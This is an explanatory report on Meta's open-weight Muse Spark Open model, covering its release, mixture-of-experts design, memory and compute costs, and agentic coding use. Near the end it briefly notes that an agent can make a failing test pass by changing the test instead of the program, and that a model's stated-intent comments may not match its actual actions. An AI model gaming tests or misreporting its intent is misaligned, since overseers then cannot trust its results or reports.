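# Muse Spark Open: Meta's 816-billion-parameter open-weight model

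## What Meta released on October 15, 2026

Muse Spark Open is a large language model that Meta built for coding and for agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Meta released it on October 15, 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it, subject to a license. It is the first model in the Muse Spark line available this way.

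### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that combines them with whatever the user types. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. They start out close to random. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text (and, for a model like this one, images and sound), and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model predicts the material better. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model outputs.

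A model's input and output are made up of tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. To answer a question, the software splits the question into tokens and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference. A thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand runs, so longer answers require more computation.

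Muse Spark Open has a context window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words at the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token. The context window is the limit on how much the model can take into account on each run, including the instructions, any attached files, and whatever it has already written. Few conversations come near that limit, but agents can, because they accumulate source code, error messages and web pages as they work.

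### Downloading a model and renting one

Most people who use AI rely on a model running on a company's servers. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and the servers return the answer. Claude and ChatGPT work this way. The company can log requests, add filters, change the price, and replace or retire the model. Customers who object can leave, but they can't take the model with them because they never receive its weights.

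An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, under whatever license comes with them. Developers can then customize it, which is the difference The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) highlights. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the original developer stops supporting it, and users who run it on their own machines don't have to send their prompts to anyone. But they have to supply the hardware, and they go without the filters and monitors that a provider would normally run around the model.

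People can also rent an open-weight model. A hosting company downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access through an API. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same weights and compete on price and speed. Many users will probably rent Muse Spark Open, because a model with 816 billion parameters needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

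### The model and where to get it

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has a one-million-token context window and 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. The model uses only the active parameters to process any one token.

The model takes in text, images, video and audio, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026). It answers in text, including computer code and the commands an agent uses to operate its tools. The evidence on output is a little indirect because it concerns the hosted model from which Meta made the open one. OpenRouter's catalog page for that hosted model, *Muse Spark 1.2*, lists text as the only output. In April, Fortune (2026) described the first Muse Spark as able to output images as well, but Meta has a separate model, Muse Image, for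 making pictures.

The open model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which had been available through Meta's services since August, with additional safety post-training. This is a round of training after the main run that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta added it before publishing the weights because a downloaded copy has no provider's guardrails around it. The title of a post by Meta's team working on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, omits this difference: *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The open model and the hosted 1.2 are closely related but have different weights, so a test score for one may not hold exactly for the other.

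The PyTorch team adds that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta has kept closed. A base model is the network after the main training run and before post-training. Differences in how the two models behave should therefore come mostly from post-training, and outsiders now have weights derived from the same base model as a product Meta still sells.

Meta put the weights on four sites:

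- Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models
- Amazon SageMaker AI
- Google Cloud Model Garden
- Microsoft Foundry Models

The download on Hugging Face is gated, according to a page about the Muse models by Mixpeek, which sells data-indexing software. This means visitors have to log in and request access before getting the files. Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License, which lets many developers use the model for free.

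For people who don't want to run the model themselves, Meta named seven companies that offered it by API on the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. A second list at the end of the announcement omits Groq and Nebius without explanation. Unlike the others, OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies' servers. It also lists the closed Muse Spark 1.2, so a model's presence there doesn't show that its weights are public.

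Meta prepared the model for the inference engines that most developers already use, including vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Apple's MLX, and for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and performs the token-by-token calculation. Meta also supplied its own versions of some of the small routines that run constantly during inference. PyTorch reports that these routines ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as hand-written equivalents on NVIDIA's GB300 chips. A faster routine has little effect on total output if the system spends most of its time on other work. On AMD's MI350 chips, where the routines improved by similar amounts, the output of the whole system rose by 3 percent.

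On release day, Meta added support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool that developers can use to train the model further. Unsloth, an outside company, converted the model for use with llama.cpp and posted the copy as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* under Meta's license, which nobody outside Meta could have done with Muse Spark 1.3.

### Alexandr Wang's claim, and the lab behind the model

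Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that Muse Spark Open "is the most capable US open-weight model to date". Meta makes the same claim in the title of its announcement.

Wang's claim does not compare Muse Spark Open with Chinese models or with closed models, including Meta's own. An AFP report in The Straits Times says observers have regarded three Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM, as the open-weight front-runners worldwide. Meta separately claimed that Muse Spark Open rivals the Chinese models and in some cases does better. Either claim could be true without the other, and they require different evidence.

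Wang came to Meta from Scale AI, a company he cofounded that prepares training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI and made him chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta then went on a hiring spree, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, makes the Muse models. Its stated goal is "personal superintelligence for everyone", which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls "grandiose". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, and Meta uses "personal" to mean that such AI would work for each individual user.

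The reorganization followed a bad year for Llama, Meta's model series before Muse. Llama's weights were open, and many developers had built products on them. But the models had a middling reception, and critics alleged that Llama 4, the last major version, had been trained on the answers to benchmark tests, which would have inflated its scores. Meta started over with Muse and kept the weights of the first Muse Spark closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as Meta's first AI model without open weights.

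### The Muse family

Meta also uses the name Muse for several products other than Muse Spark Open. "Muse" on its own is a personal agent for consumers that launched on September 8. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and has a free tier and two paid ones, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. Muse Code is a coding agent. Meta introduced two media models, Muse Image and Muse Video, on July 7, and its developer site offers a third, Muse Voice Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

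That leaves nine general-purpose language models, which Meta released between April and November 2026. Two of them have open weights.

- April 8: Muse Spark, closed. The public could use it on Meta's website and in its app. Outside developers got only a "private preview" of the API for selected partners, which in Fortune's judgment made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.
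- July 9: Muse Spark 1.1, closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* claims major gains in coding and in the use of tools and computers. Osmani, a software engineer, praised the low price but wrote that many people felt the closed release as a loss, because Llama had made open weights mainstream.
- August 5: Muse Spark 1.2, closed at release. It arrived together with Muse Code, as Campbell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*, reported. This is the parent of Muse Spark Open.
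- August 10: Muse Glimmer, open. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta's description of the model, which a Hugging Face user reproduces in arpecious, *Optime 30B*, gives its license as Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive one. On the same day Meta said that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported.
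- September 2: Muse Spark 1.3, closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) offers it through Muse Code and Meta's API.
- October 12: Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models. Wonder is available through the API and Muse Code, while Wonder Full is only for Muse Code subscribers, a restriction that Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, also points out.
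- October 15: Muse Spark Open, open.
- November 9: Muse Ember, closed. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a cheap model for the routine work that agents repeat all day. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Meta's own API and Muse Code as the only ways to use it. Ember appears to be the latest Muse model as of early December 2026.

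When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, the model's parent was ten weeks old, and the parent's successor, 1.3, had been on sale for six weeks. Meta had released the stronger Wonder models three days earlier. The following week, Kitson (2026) wrote in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary. Meta also released Ember, the smallest and cheapest model in the family that it sells by API, without downloadable weights, so size alone does not determine which models Meta opens.

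## How 816 billion parameters can run at the cost of 42 billion

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, about 5 percent, to process each token. That number roughly determines how much arithmetic the model does per token, and therefore much of its speed and running cost. A machine running the model still needs enough memory to hold all 816 billion. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, and most large open-weight models now use it.

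### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Like other large language models, Muse Spark Open represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each revise it. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 62 layers for this model and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a river mentioned in the previous sentence. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same large feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

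The router has one vector $r_i$ for each expert $i$. When a token's vector $x$ arrives, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It computes a score for every expert, $s_i = r_i \cdot x$, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $T$.
3. It converts their scores into shares $g_i$ that add up to 1.
4. It runs $x$ through each expert in $T$, multiplies each output $E_i(x)$ by that expert's share, and adds up the results.

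In one formula:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the sum on to the next layer.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, two of which run for each token, and each vector has two numbers. The token's vector is (1, 2).

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.73 |
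| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | not chosen |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | not chosen |

A and C have the highest scores. Since $e^2$ is 7.39 and $e^1$ is 2.72, A's share is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and C's is 0.27. If A outputs (4, 0) and C outputs (0, 4), the combined output is (2.92, 1.08). All the saved computation comes from not running B and D, but the model must still keep them because other tokens may need them. For example, if the next token's vector is (2, −1), the scores become −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the layer runs C and D.

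Models differ in how they choose experts and combine their outputs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a recent open model whose router scores each expert independently, using a sigmoid function, and rescales the shares to add up to 2.5. Muse Spark Open picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer. It first compresses the token's vector from 8,192 numbers to 4,096, so each expert can be smaller. It also rescales each expert's output to a standard size before combining them, so an expert can't dominate the sum just by producing large numbers. Many similar models, including Marin's, add one or two shared experts that process every token, but Muse Spark Open has none.

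### What the design saves

The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, or 5.1 percent, for each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs roughly 84 billion operations per token. A dense model with 816 billion parameters would need about 1.6 trillion, or 19 times as many.

The computation needed for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Muse Spark Open always writes out some reasoning before it answers, according to *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026), an explainer that draws on Hugging Face's launch post. Users can choose among four levels of effort but can't turn the reasoning off. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about 840 trillion operations, however short the final answer is.

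Hugging Face says the experts hold about 97 percent of the model's parameters. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or one thirty-second. If Meta counts everything outside the experts as active, its totals of 816 billion parameters and 42 billion active ones imply that the experts hold about 799 billion, just under 98 percent, so Hugging Face probably rounded down. Each token would then use about 25 billion parameters in the experts and 17 billion in attention and the other parts that every token passes through. The model has 15,872 experts in all, each with about 50 million parameters.

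Alibaba's smaller Qwen models provide some evidence that having fewer active parameters makes a model faster. Raschka, in *Blog and Notes*, compared two of them on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so all 27 billion are active. The Qwen4 model generated tokens 4.8 times as fast, despite being larger. If speed depended only on active parameters, it would have been nine times as fast. This is only a rough test, because the models come from different generations and differ in other ways. It suggests that the speedup is large but less than proportional to the reduction in active parameters.

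### Why all 816 billion have to stay in memory

The router chooses eight of a layer's 256 experts only when a token reaches that layer, so any of them might be needed. Software can keep some experts on disk and fetch them on demand, but it might then have to move billions of parameters for a single token, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Owen compares this to a hospital that has to employ 256 doctors even though each patient sees only eight.

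Servers also have reason to keep everything loaded because they process many users' tokens together. If 100 tokens go through a layer at once and the router spreads them evenly and independently, about 96 percent of the experts get at least one token, so the server must read nearly the whole layer from memory. It still does only 5 percent of a dense model's arithmetic for each token, and one read of the layer serves the whole batch. A long prompt from a single user has the same effect, because the model processes many of its tokens at once.

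### Load balancing, and what the experts learn

Training a router is difficult because small chance differences between experts can grow. An expert that happens to get more tokens at the start gets more training and becomes more useful, so the router sends it even more tokens. Without correction, a few experts can end up processing most of the tokens while the rest stay close to their random starting values, taking up memory without improving the model.

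Uneven routing also wastes hardware. Developers usually divide the experts among many chips. In a batch of 3,200 tokens, each of Muse Spark Open's experts should get 100 on average. If one gets 400, its chip needs about four times as long for its share of that layer, and the other chips have to wait.

Developers therefore push the router to spread work evenly across experts. One method penalizes uneven use during training. Another slightly raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones. Raschka lists adjustments of this type in a 295-billion-parameter model from Tencent. Marin's developers used quantile balancing, which is based on the distribution of the router's scores.

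Despite their name, the experts may not specialize in subjects such as Python or medicine. Owen writes that they don't, though without citing a measurement, and the way training works makes this plausible. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so a single token passes through 496 experts, and the next token may go through a mostly different set. Balancing also discourages broad specialists, because an expert on Python would be overloaded whenever a batch contained mostly Python code. An expert may still respond to some pattern in the text, but not necessarily one that a person would recognize or could name.

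A company that wants to shrink the model into a coding assistant would have to measure which experts its own work rarely uses, then check how removing them affects the results. It can't simply delete the experts on subjects it doesn't need, such as medicine and poetry.

### The published architecture

Meta's announcement omits the number of layers, the number of experts and the training data. The structure is public anyway, because inference engines need it to run the model. Open-weight models normally come with a configuration file that lists these settings. An Oakland University handout on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shows typical entries: 36 layers, 128 experts per layer, and 4 experts per token.

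For Muse Spark Open, Hugging Face and Raschka agree on 8 of 256 experts. Raschka adds these details about the rest of the model:

- Of the 62 attention layers, 46 are local, meaning that they look back only over a limited window of recent tokens. The other 16 are global and look at the whole context.
- The local layers use rotary position embedding, a way of encoding how far apart two tokens are. The global layers have no position encoding at all.
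- Learned gates control how much of each layer's result goes into the token's vector.
- The vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, the same number as Muse Glimmer's.

Muse Spark Open resembles Muse Glimmer, the small model that Meta opened in August, in more than vocabulary. Both have the same type of attention and the same three-to-one mix of local and global layers. The main difference is that Glimmer is dense. Muse Spark Open looks like a much larger version of Glimmer with experts in place of the single feed-forward network.

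Other American developers have arrived at similar designs. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that also combines very sparse experts with alternating local and global attention to make inference efficient. Both models also have gated attention, which Arcee added to improve its model's understanding of context. Marin shares most of these features, including the compressed vectors. Any advantage Muse Spark Open has over other open models therefore probably comes more from its size and training than from an unusual architecture.

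Images and sound enter as additional tokens. A separate network, called an encoder, converts a picture into the type of vectors the main model uses for text. Muse Spark Open has the same image encoder design as Glimmer, according to Hugging Face. *How Muse Glimmer Fits an Agent on Your Device* (Koutsky, 2026) notes that Glimmer has no separate attention layers for images, so the picture's vectors go through the same layers as the words around them. Muse Spark Open presumably works the same way.

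Audio is new in the open model. The audio encoder produces 12.5 tokens per second of sound, so an hour-long recording takes up 45,000 tokens, or about 4 percent of the context window. A video with a soundtrack uses more because its frames also take up tokens.

The released files don't show how Meta trained the model. They contain the finished weights but not the training text, the number of training tokens or the load-balancing method, and Meta's announcement doesn't give these details either. PyTorch's post says only that the training drew on real developer workflows, such as debugging sessions and multi-file changes. Dial, in contrast, reports that Marin trained on 18 trillion tokens, publishes the training loss for the whole run, and explains the experiments behind each design choice. Outsiders could use this information to try to reproduce Marin, but for Muse Spark Open they can copy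 the structure and would have to guess at much of the rest.

### What a million-token context costs

Attention takes more computation as a conversation grows. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the new token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the inference engine computes them once and stores them in the KV cache.

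Raschka puts Muse Spark Open's cache at 248 KiB per token, with two bytes per number. That is 4 KiB for each layer, enough for a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of the same length. A single conversation that fills the context of 1,048,576 tokens therefore needs 266 gigabytes of cache, in addition to the memory for the weights. Hugging Face gives the same figure for the cache.

Grouped-query attention keeps the cache from being even larger. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, each comparing tokens in its own way. In Muse Spark Open, groups of heads share keys and values instead of each head having its own, as in the original design. The 248 KiB figure already includes this reduction.

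The local layers can cut the total much further. They attend only to tokens within their window, so an inference engine can discard their older keys and values. In Glimmer the window is 2,048 tokens. If Muse Spark Open has the same one, the cache for all 46 local layers stops growing at about 0.4 gigabytes. Only the 16 global layers keep adding to it, at 64 KiB per token, and the total for a full context is about 69 gigabytes, compared with 266 gigabytes if the engine keeps everything. The drawback is that three-quarters of the layers have no direct access to tokens outside their window and depend on the global layers for information from earlier tokens.

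The Chinese rivals limit their caches differently. Kimi K3 and the GLM models use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size running summary, so its cache grows by 27 KiB per token, against 93 KiB for GLM-5.2. Raschka's gallery classes Muse Spark Open's cache as high and GLM-5.2's as moderate, but this ranking assumes that Muse Spark Open's local layers keep every entry. When those layers discard old entries, a full context takes about 69 gigabytes in Muse Spark Open, compared with 29 in Kimi K3 and 100 in GLM-5.2.

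Types of attention can differ in performance as well as memory use. In a separate guide to model architectures, Raschka discusses tests that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, ran for its V2 model. In those tests, grouped-query attention appeared to perform worse than the original design, while latent attention performed slightly better. The tests involved an older model from another company, so they don't show that Muse Spark Open would have gained from switching.

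The figure of 84 billion operations per token leaves out the arithmetic that a long context adds. Each global layer has to compare the new token with every earlier one, and the number of operations depends on the total width of the queries. If that equals the width of the model's vectors, 8,192, which is a common choice, then every earlier token adds about 524,000 operations across the 16 global layers. At around 160,000 tokens of context, attention then requires as much arithmetic as all the active parameters. At a million tokens it requires about 550 billion operations, more than six times as much. The local layers keep this number down considerably, since 62 global layers would need over 2 trillion. The comparison with a 42-billion-parameter model therefore works best for short and medium-length prompts, and less well for an agent that has filled most of the window with source code.

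### Faster kernels and a 3 percent gain

The price of each token also depends on how efficiently the software uses the chip. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might rescale a vector. Engineers have usually written the fastest kernels by hand, each for one type of chip. Helion, a language from the PyTorch project, lets them write a kernel once, and software then searches for the version that runs fastest on the chip they are using.

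The faster routines that Meta released with Muse Spark Open are kernels written in Helion. They ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as hand-written ones, yet the output of the whole system on AMD's MI350 rose by only 3 percent. PyTorch doesn't explain the gap, but a standard formula called Amdahl's law does. If a fraction $p$ of the running time becomes $s$ times as fast, the system as a whole speeds up by

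$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If kernels that run twice as fast raised overall output by 3 percent, they must have taken up about 6 percent of the original running time. For kernels that run 3.95 times as fast, the figure is about 4 percent. These small shares are consistent with the operations that PyTorch names, which include rotary position embedding, a rescaling step called RMSNorm, and the conversion of numbers to fewer bits. Each does a small amount of work on every number in a vector, far less than the multiplications that involve the 42 billion active parameters or the transfers of data between chips. If the improved kernels took up 5 percent of the time, making them infinitely fast would have raised output by only 5.3 percent.

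Even with a gain of only 3 percent, a company with 1,000 of these chips could do the same work with about 29 fewer. Meta also supplied what PyTorch calls megakernels, which combine several operations into one program, or kernel. Starting a kernel takes a little time, and separate kernels often have to write their results to memory for the next one to read back. These delays matter most when a system needs to answer one user quickly, because each kernel then has little work to do. Megakernels therefore mainly shorten the wait for an answer, so a figure for total output may not reflect their benefit.

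### Sizes next to Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | 84 billion |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 80 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 208 billion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 100% | 54 billion |

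The operation counts are two per active parameter, without the extra cost of a long context.

GLM 5.3 is close to Muse Spark Open in both total and active size. Its row uses the figures Z.ai gave for GLM-5, which has the same architecture. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM 5.3 and 5.2 share a base model and that the files for 5.2 contain about 753 billion parameters, slightly more than Z.ai's official figure. The routing is also similar. ApXML, a model catalog, lists GLM 5.3 as using 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert.

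Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts in each layer, has 3.4 times as many parameters as Muse Spark Open and needs 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model from Raschka's speed test, has one-thirtieth of Muse Spark Open's parameters, so it fits on much cheaper hardware, but it does almost two-thirds as much arithmetic per token.

Active size gives only a rough idea of how fast a hosted model will be. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 102 tokens per second for Muse Spark Open, 67 for GLM 5.3 and 43 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is the slowest, as its active size would suggest. But GLM 5.3 is a third slower than Muse Spark Open even though it has slightly fewer active parameters. Differences in attention, in the hosts' hardware and in how many users share each machine could all contribute.

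Muse Spark Open isn't the largest American open-weight model by total or active parameters. Thinking Machines Lab released one in July with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active. Size therefore doesn't support Wang's claim that Muse Spark Open is the most capable US model.

The number of active parameters may also become a less reliable guide to how much computation a model needs. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which followed on November 23, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. This increases the number of layer passes by more than a third without adding parameters, so an estimate of two operations per active parameter would be too low.

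## What "built for coding and agents" means

Meta says it built Muse Spark Open for "coding and agentic work". Most language models can write code on request, so "agentic" is the more distinctive part of that description. An agent runs the code it has written, reads the result and chooses the next step, sometimes hundreds of times before a person looks at the outcome.

A programmer could use the same model in three ways. With code completion, she types half a line and the model supplies the rest. With a chatbot, she pastes in an error message, then copies the suggested fix into her program and tests it. With an agent, she describes the bug, and the agent finds the faulty file, changes it and tests the change. NVIDIA (2026), which makes the chips Meta trained the model on, makes a similar distinction between "single-shot completions" and work such as changing many files or recovering from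 failed tests.

### One bug fix as a loop

Suppose a calendar app shows some events a day early for users in Tokyo. An agent might fix it like this:

1. **Read.** It searches the repository (the folder that holds the program's code) for the parts that handle dates, and opens three files.
2. **Plan.** It writes that the app picks the day before converting the time to the user's time zone, and that two files need changes.
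3. **Edit.** It changes the two files.
4. **Test.** It runs the project's 213 automatic tests. One fails.
5. **Read the failure.** The error message shows that birthdays now appear on the wrong day. All-day events have a date but no time, so the app shouldn't convert them.
6. **Correct.** It adds an exception for all-day events and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it reports what it changed.

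A chatbot would have stopped after the first edit, and the user would have found out about the birthdays later. The agent got further because the failed test gave the model information it didn't have when it wrote the first fix.

### Tool calls, the harness and subagents

The model only outputs tokens, so it can't open a file or run a test by itself. A program called a harness carries out these actions for it. To run a test, for example, the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the test command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation, and runs the model again. It can also wait for a person's approval before risky steps like deleting files.

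Operating a desktop program works the same way, with screenshots in place of test results. Meta shows the hosted Muse Spark finding and playing Minesweeper on a Linux computer. The model gets a screenshot, outputs a mouse click, and gets another screenshot.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the history so far, and token counts rise quickly. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of legal work with documents and spreadsheets, the top-ranked model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, used 6.92 million tokens and took 29 minutes per task. Many of those tokens are probably the same history, counted again at every call.

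When the history gets too long, the agent can replace older parts with a summary. Developers call this compaction. It frees space, but the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out unless it rereads the original file.

A million-token context window delays the problem but doesn't remove it. NVIDIA and PyTorch both say the window can hold an entire project with "thousands of files". At about ten tokens per line of code, 2,000 files would fit only if they averaged about 50 lines or less. In a larger project, the agent still has to search for the files it needs.

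An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, which is a separate run of a model with its own instructions and context. One subagent might search the documentation while another writes tests. The main agent gets a short report and doesn't have to store everything the subagent read. Meta offers developers a recipe that gives each subagent its own working copy of the repository, so subagents can't overwrite each other's edits. Subagents use extra tokens, though, and the main agent may act on a mistaken report.

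Meta's own harness is Muse Code, which runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* compares it to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its "/plan" command produces a plan that the user has to approve, "/grill" looks for weaknesses in the plan, and "/goal" keeps the agent working toward a fixed objective.

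According to The Decoder, Muse Code differs from its rivals mainly in keeping its subagents active for the whole session, which should reduce repeated searching. Other harnesses typically start a subagent for a subtask and shut it down afterward. IT-Online reports that Muse Code also records every model call, tool run, approval and edit in a log on the user's machine, so that it can resume from the same point after a crash.

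### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks are hard for agents partly because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

Self-correction changes this a great deal. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors. Only the others do lasting damage, and the chance of success becomes

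$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 99 percent, the formula gives:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

Repairs lengthen a task only slightly. If one step in 100 goes wrong and each repair takes five steps, a 100-step task grows to about 105 steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misunderstands the task at the start may get everything after that wrong too. It also doesn't account for harmless errors, such as opening an irrelevant file. The largest uncertainty is $c$, which depends on the project as well as the model. An agent can repair only the errors it detects, and errors are harder to detect in a program with few tests. It can also make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of the program, so the result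 looks right when it isn't.

### What Meta trained the model to do

PyTorch's release post says that, besides debugging and multi-file changes, the training covered long-running tasks, web browsing (including across several sites), using desktop, mobile and browser interfaces, and coordinating subagents. The post promises "higher first-attempt accuracy" and "reliable tool calling", which correspond roughly to a higher $p$ in the formula above. However, it gives no error rate per step and doesn't say what the accuracy is higher than.

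Meta also trained the model to write a comment stating its intent before it acts. A comment such as "I will now delete the old backups" gives a person the chance to step in. But the comment is only generated text and may not match the next tool call or the real cause of that call, so PyTorch's claim that users "always know what it's doing and why" is too strong. The harness's log is a better record of what the agent did.

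Meta described its training methods in August, when it released Muse Spark 1.2, the hosted parent of the open model. According to the passages quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Meta used much more computation on coding tasks than it had for 1.1, and a wider variety of training environments. The tasks included generating whole repositories, completing large projects from start to finish, and "auto-research", in which the model carries out research on its own.

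Some of this material came from the previous model, Muse Spark 1.1, which wrote programming tasks and scored how well attempted solutions met the requirements, The Decoder reports. This is a cheap way to get far more tasks than people could write. But if 1.1 misses a type of mistake when scoring solutions, the new model can learn to make it.

Meta also trained 1.2 together with Muse Code, using what it calls "rejection sampled harness trajectories". A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every tool call and result. In rejection sampling, the developer has the model attempt a task several times, discards the attempts that fail or score badly, and trains on the rest. The model learns from successful attempts in the same harness customers will use.

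*Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports Meta's own results on two coding benchmarks, and the new model improved on both. It scored 82.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 76.2 for Muse Spark 1.1, and 59.3 percent on DeepSWE v1.1, up from 53.0. It therefore failed 28 percent fewer tasks on the first and 13 percent fewer on the second. Measurements by Artificial Analysis suggest that the gain was mostly in agentic work. The firm's Agentic Index rose by about 9.6 points between the two versions, while its Coding Index rose by less than one, according to Tenten, a site for developers.

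These results fit Meta's account of the training, but they can't show which method helped because Meta changed the amount of computation, the environments and the harness training at the same time. The figures are also for the hosted version 1.2, not the open version.

Muse Code is proprietary and has no public repository, according to Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a page in an index of coding agents. A developer who wants to inspect or modify the whole system therefore has to pair Muse Spark Open with a different harness. One of Meta's own recipes pairs the hosted Muse Spark with a harness called OpenCode, so other combinations do work. They may not work as well, since the model was trained with Muse Code and learned its tools and its way of compacting history.

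The open model also lacks some later improvements. Meta drew on months of experience with Muse Code to make Muse Spark 1.3 easier to use. Meta says on its developer site that 1.3 takes fewer unnecessary turns and asks for input when it needs to. Outside developers can now attempt similar improvements by post-training the open model themselves.

### Two demonstrations on a desktop

Meta's announcement describes two tasks that Muse Spark Open carried out in Muse Code while running entirely on local machines. In one, Meta says, the model fixed bugs in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, added features and built the full app. In the other, it operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, going through footage frame by frame, picking out the strongest moments and cropping them to a vertical format.

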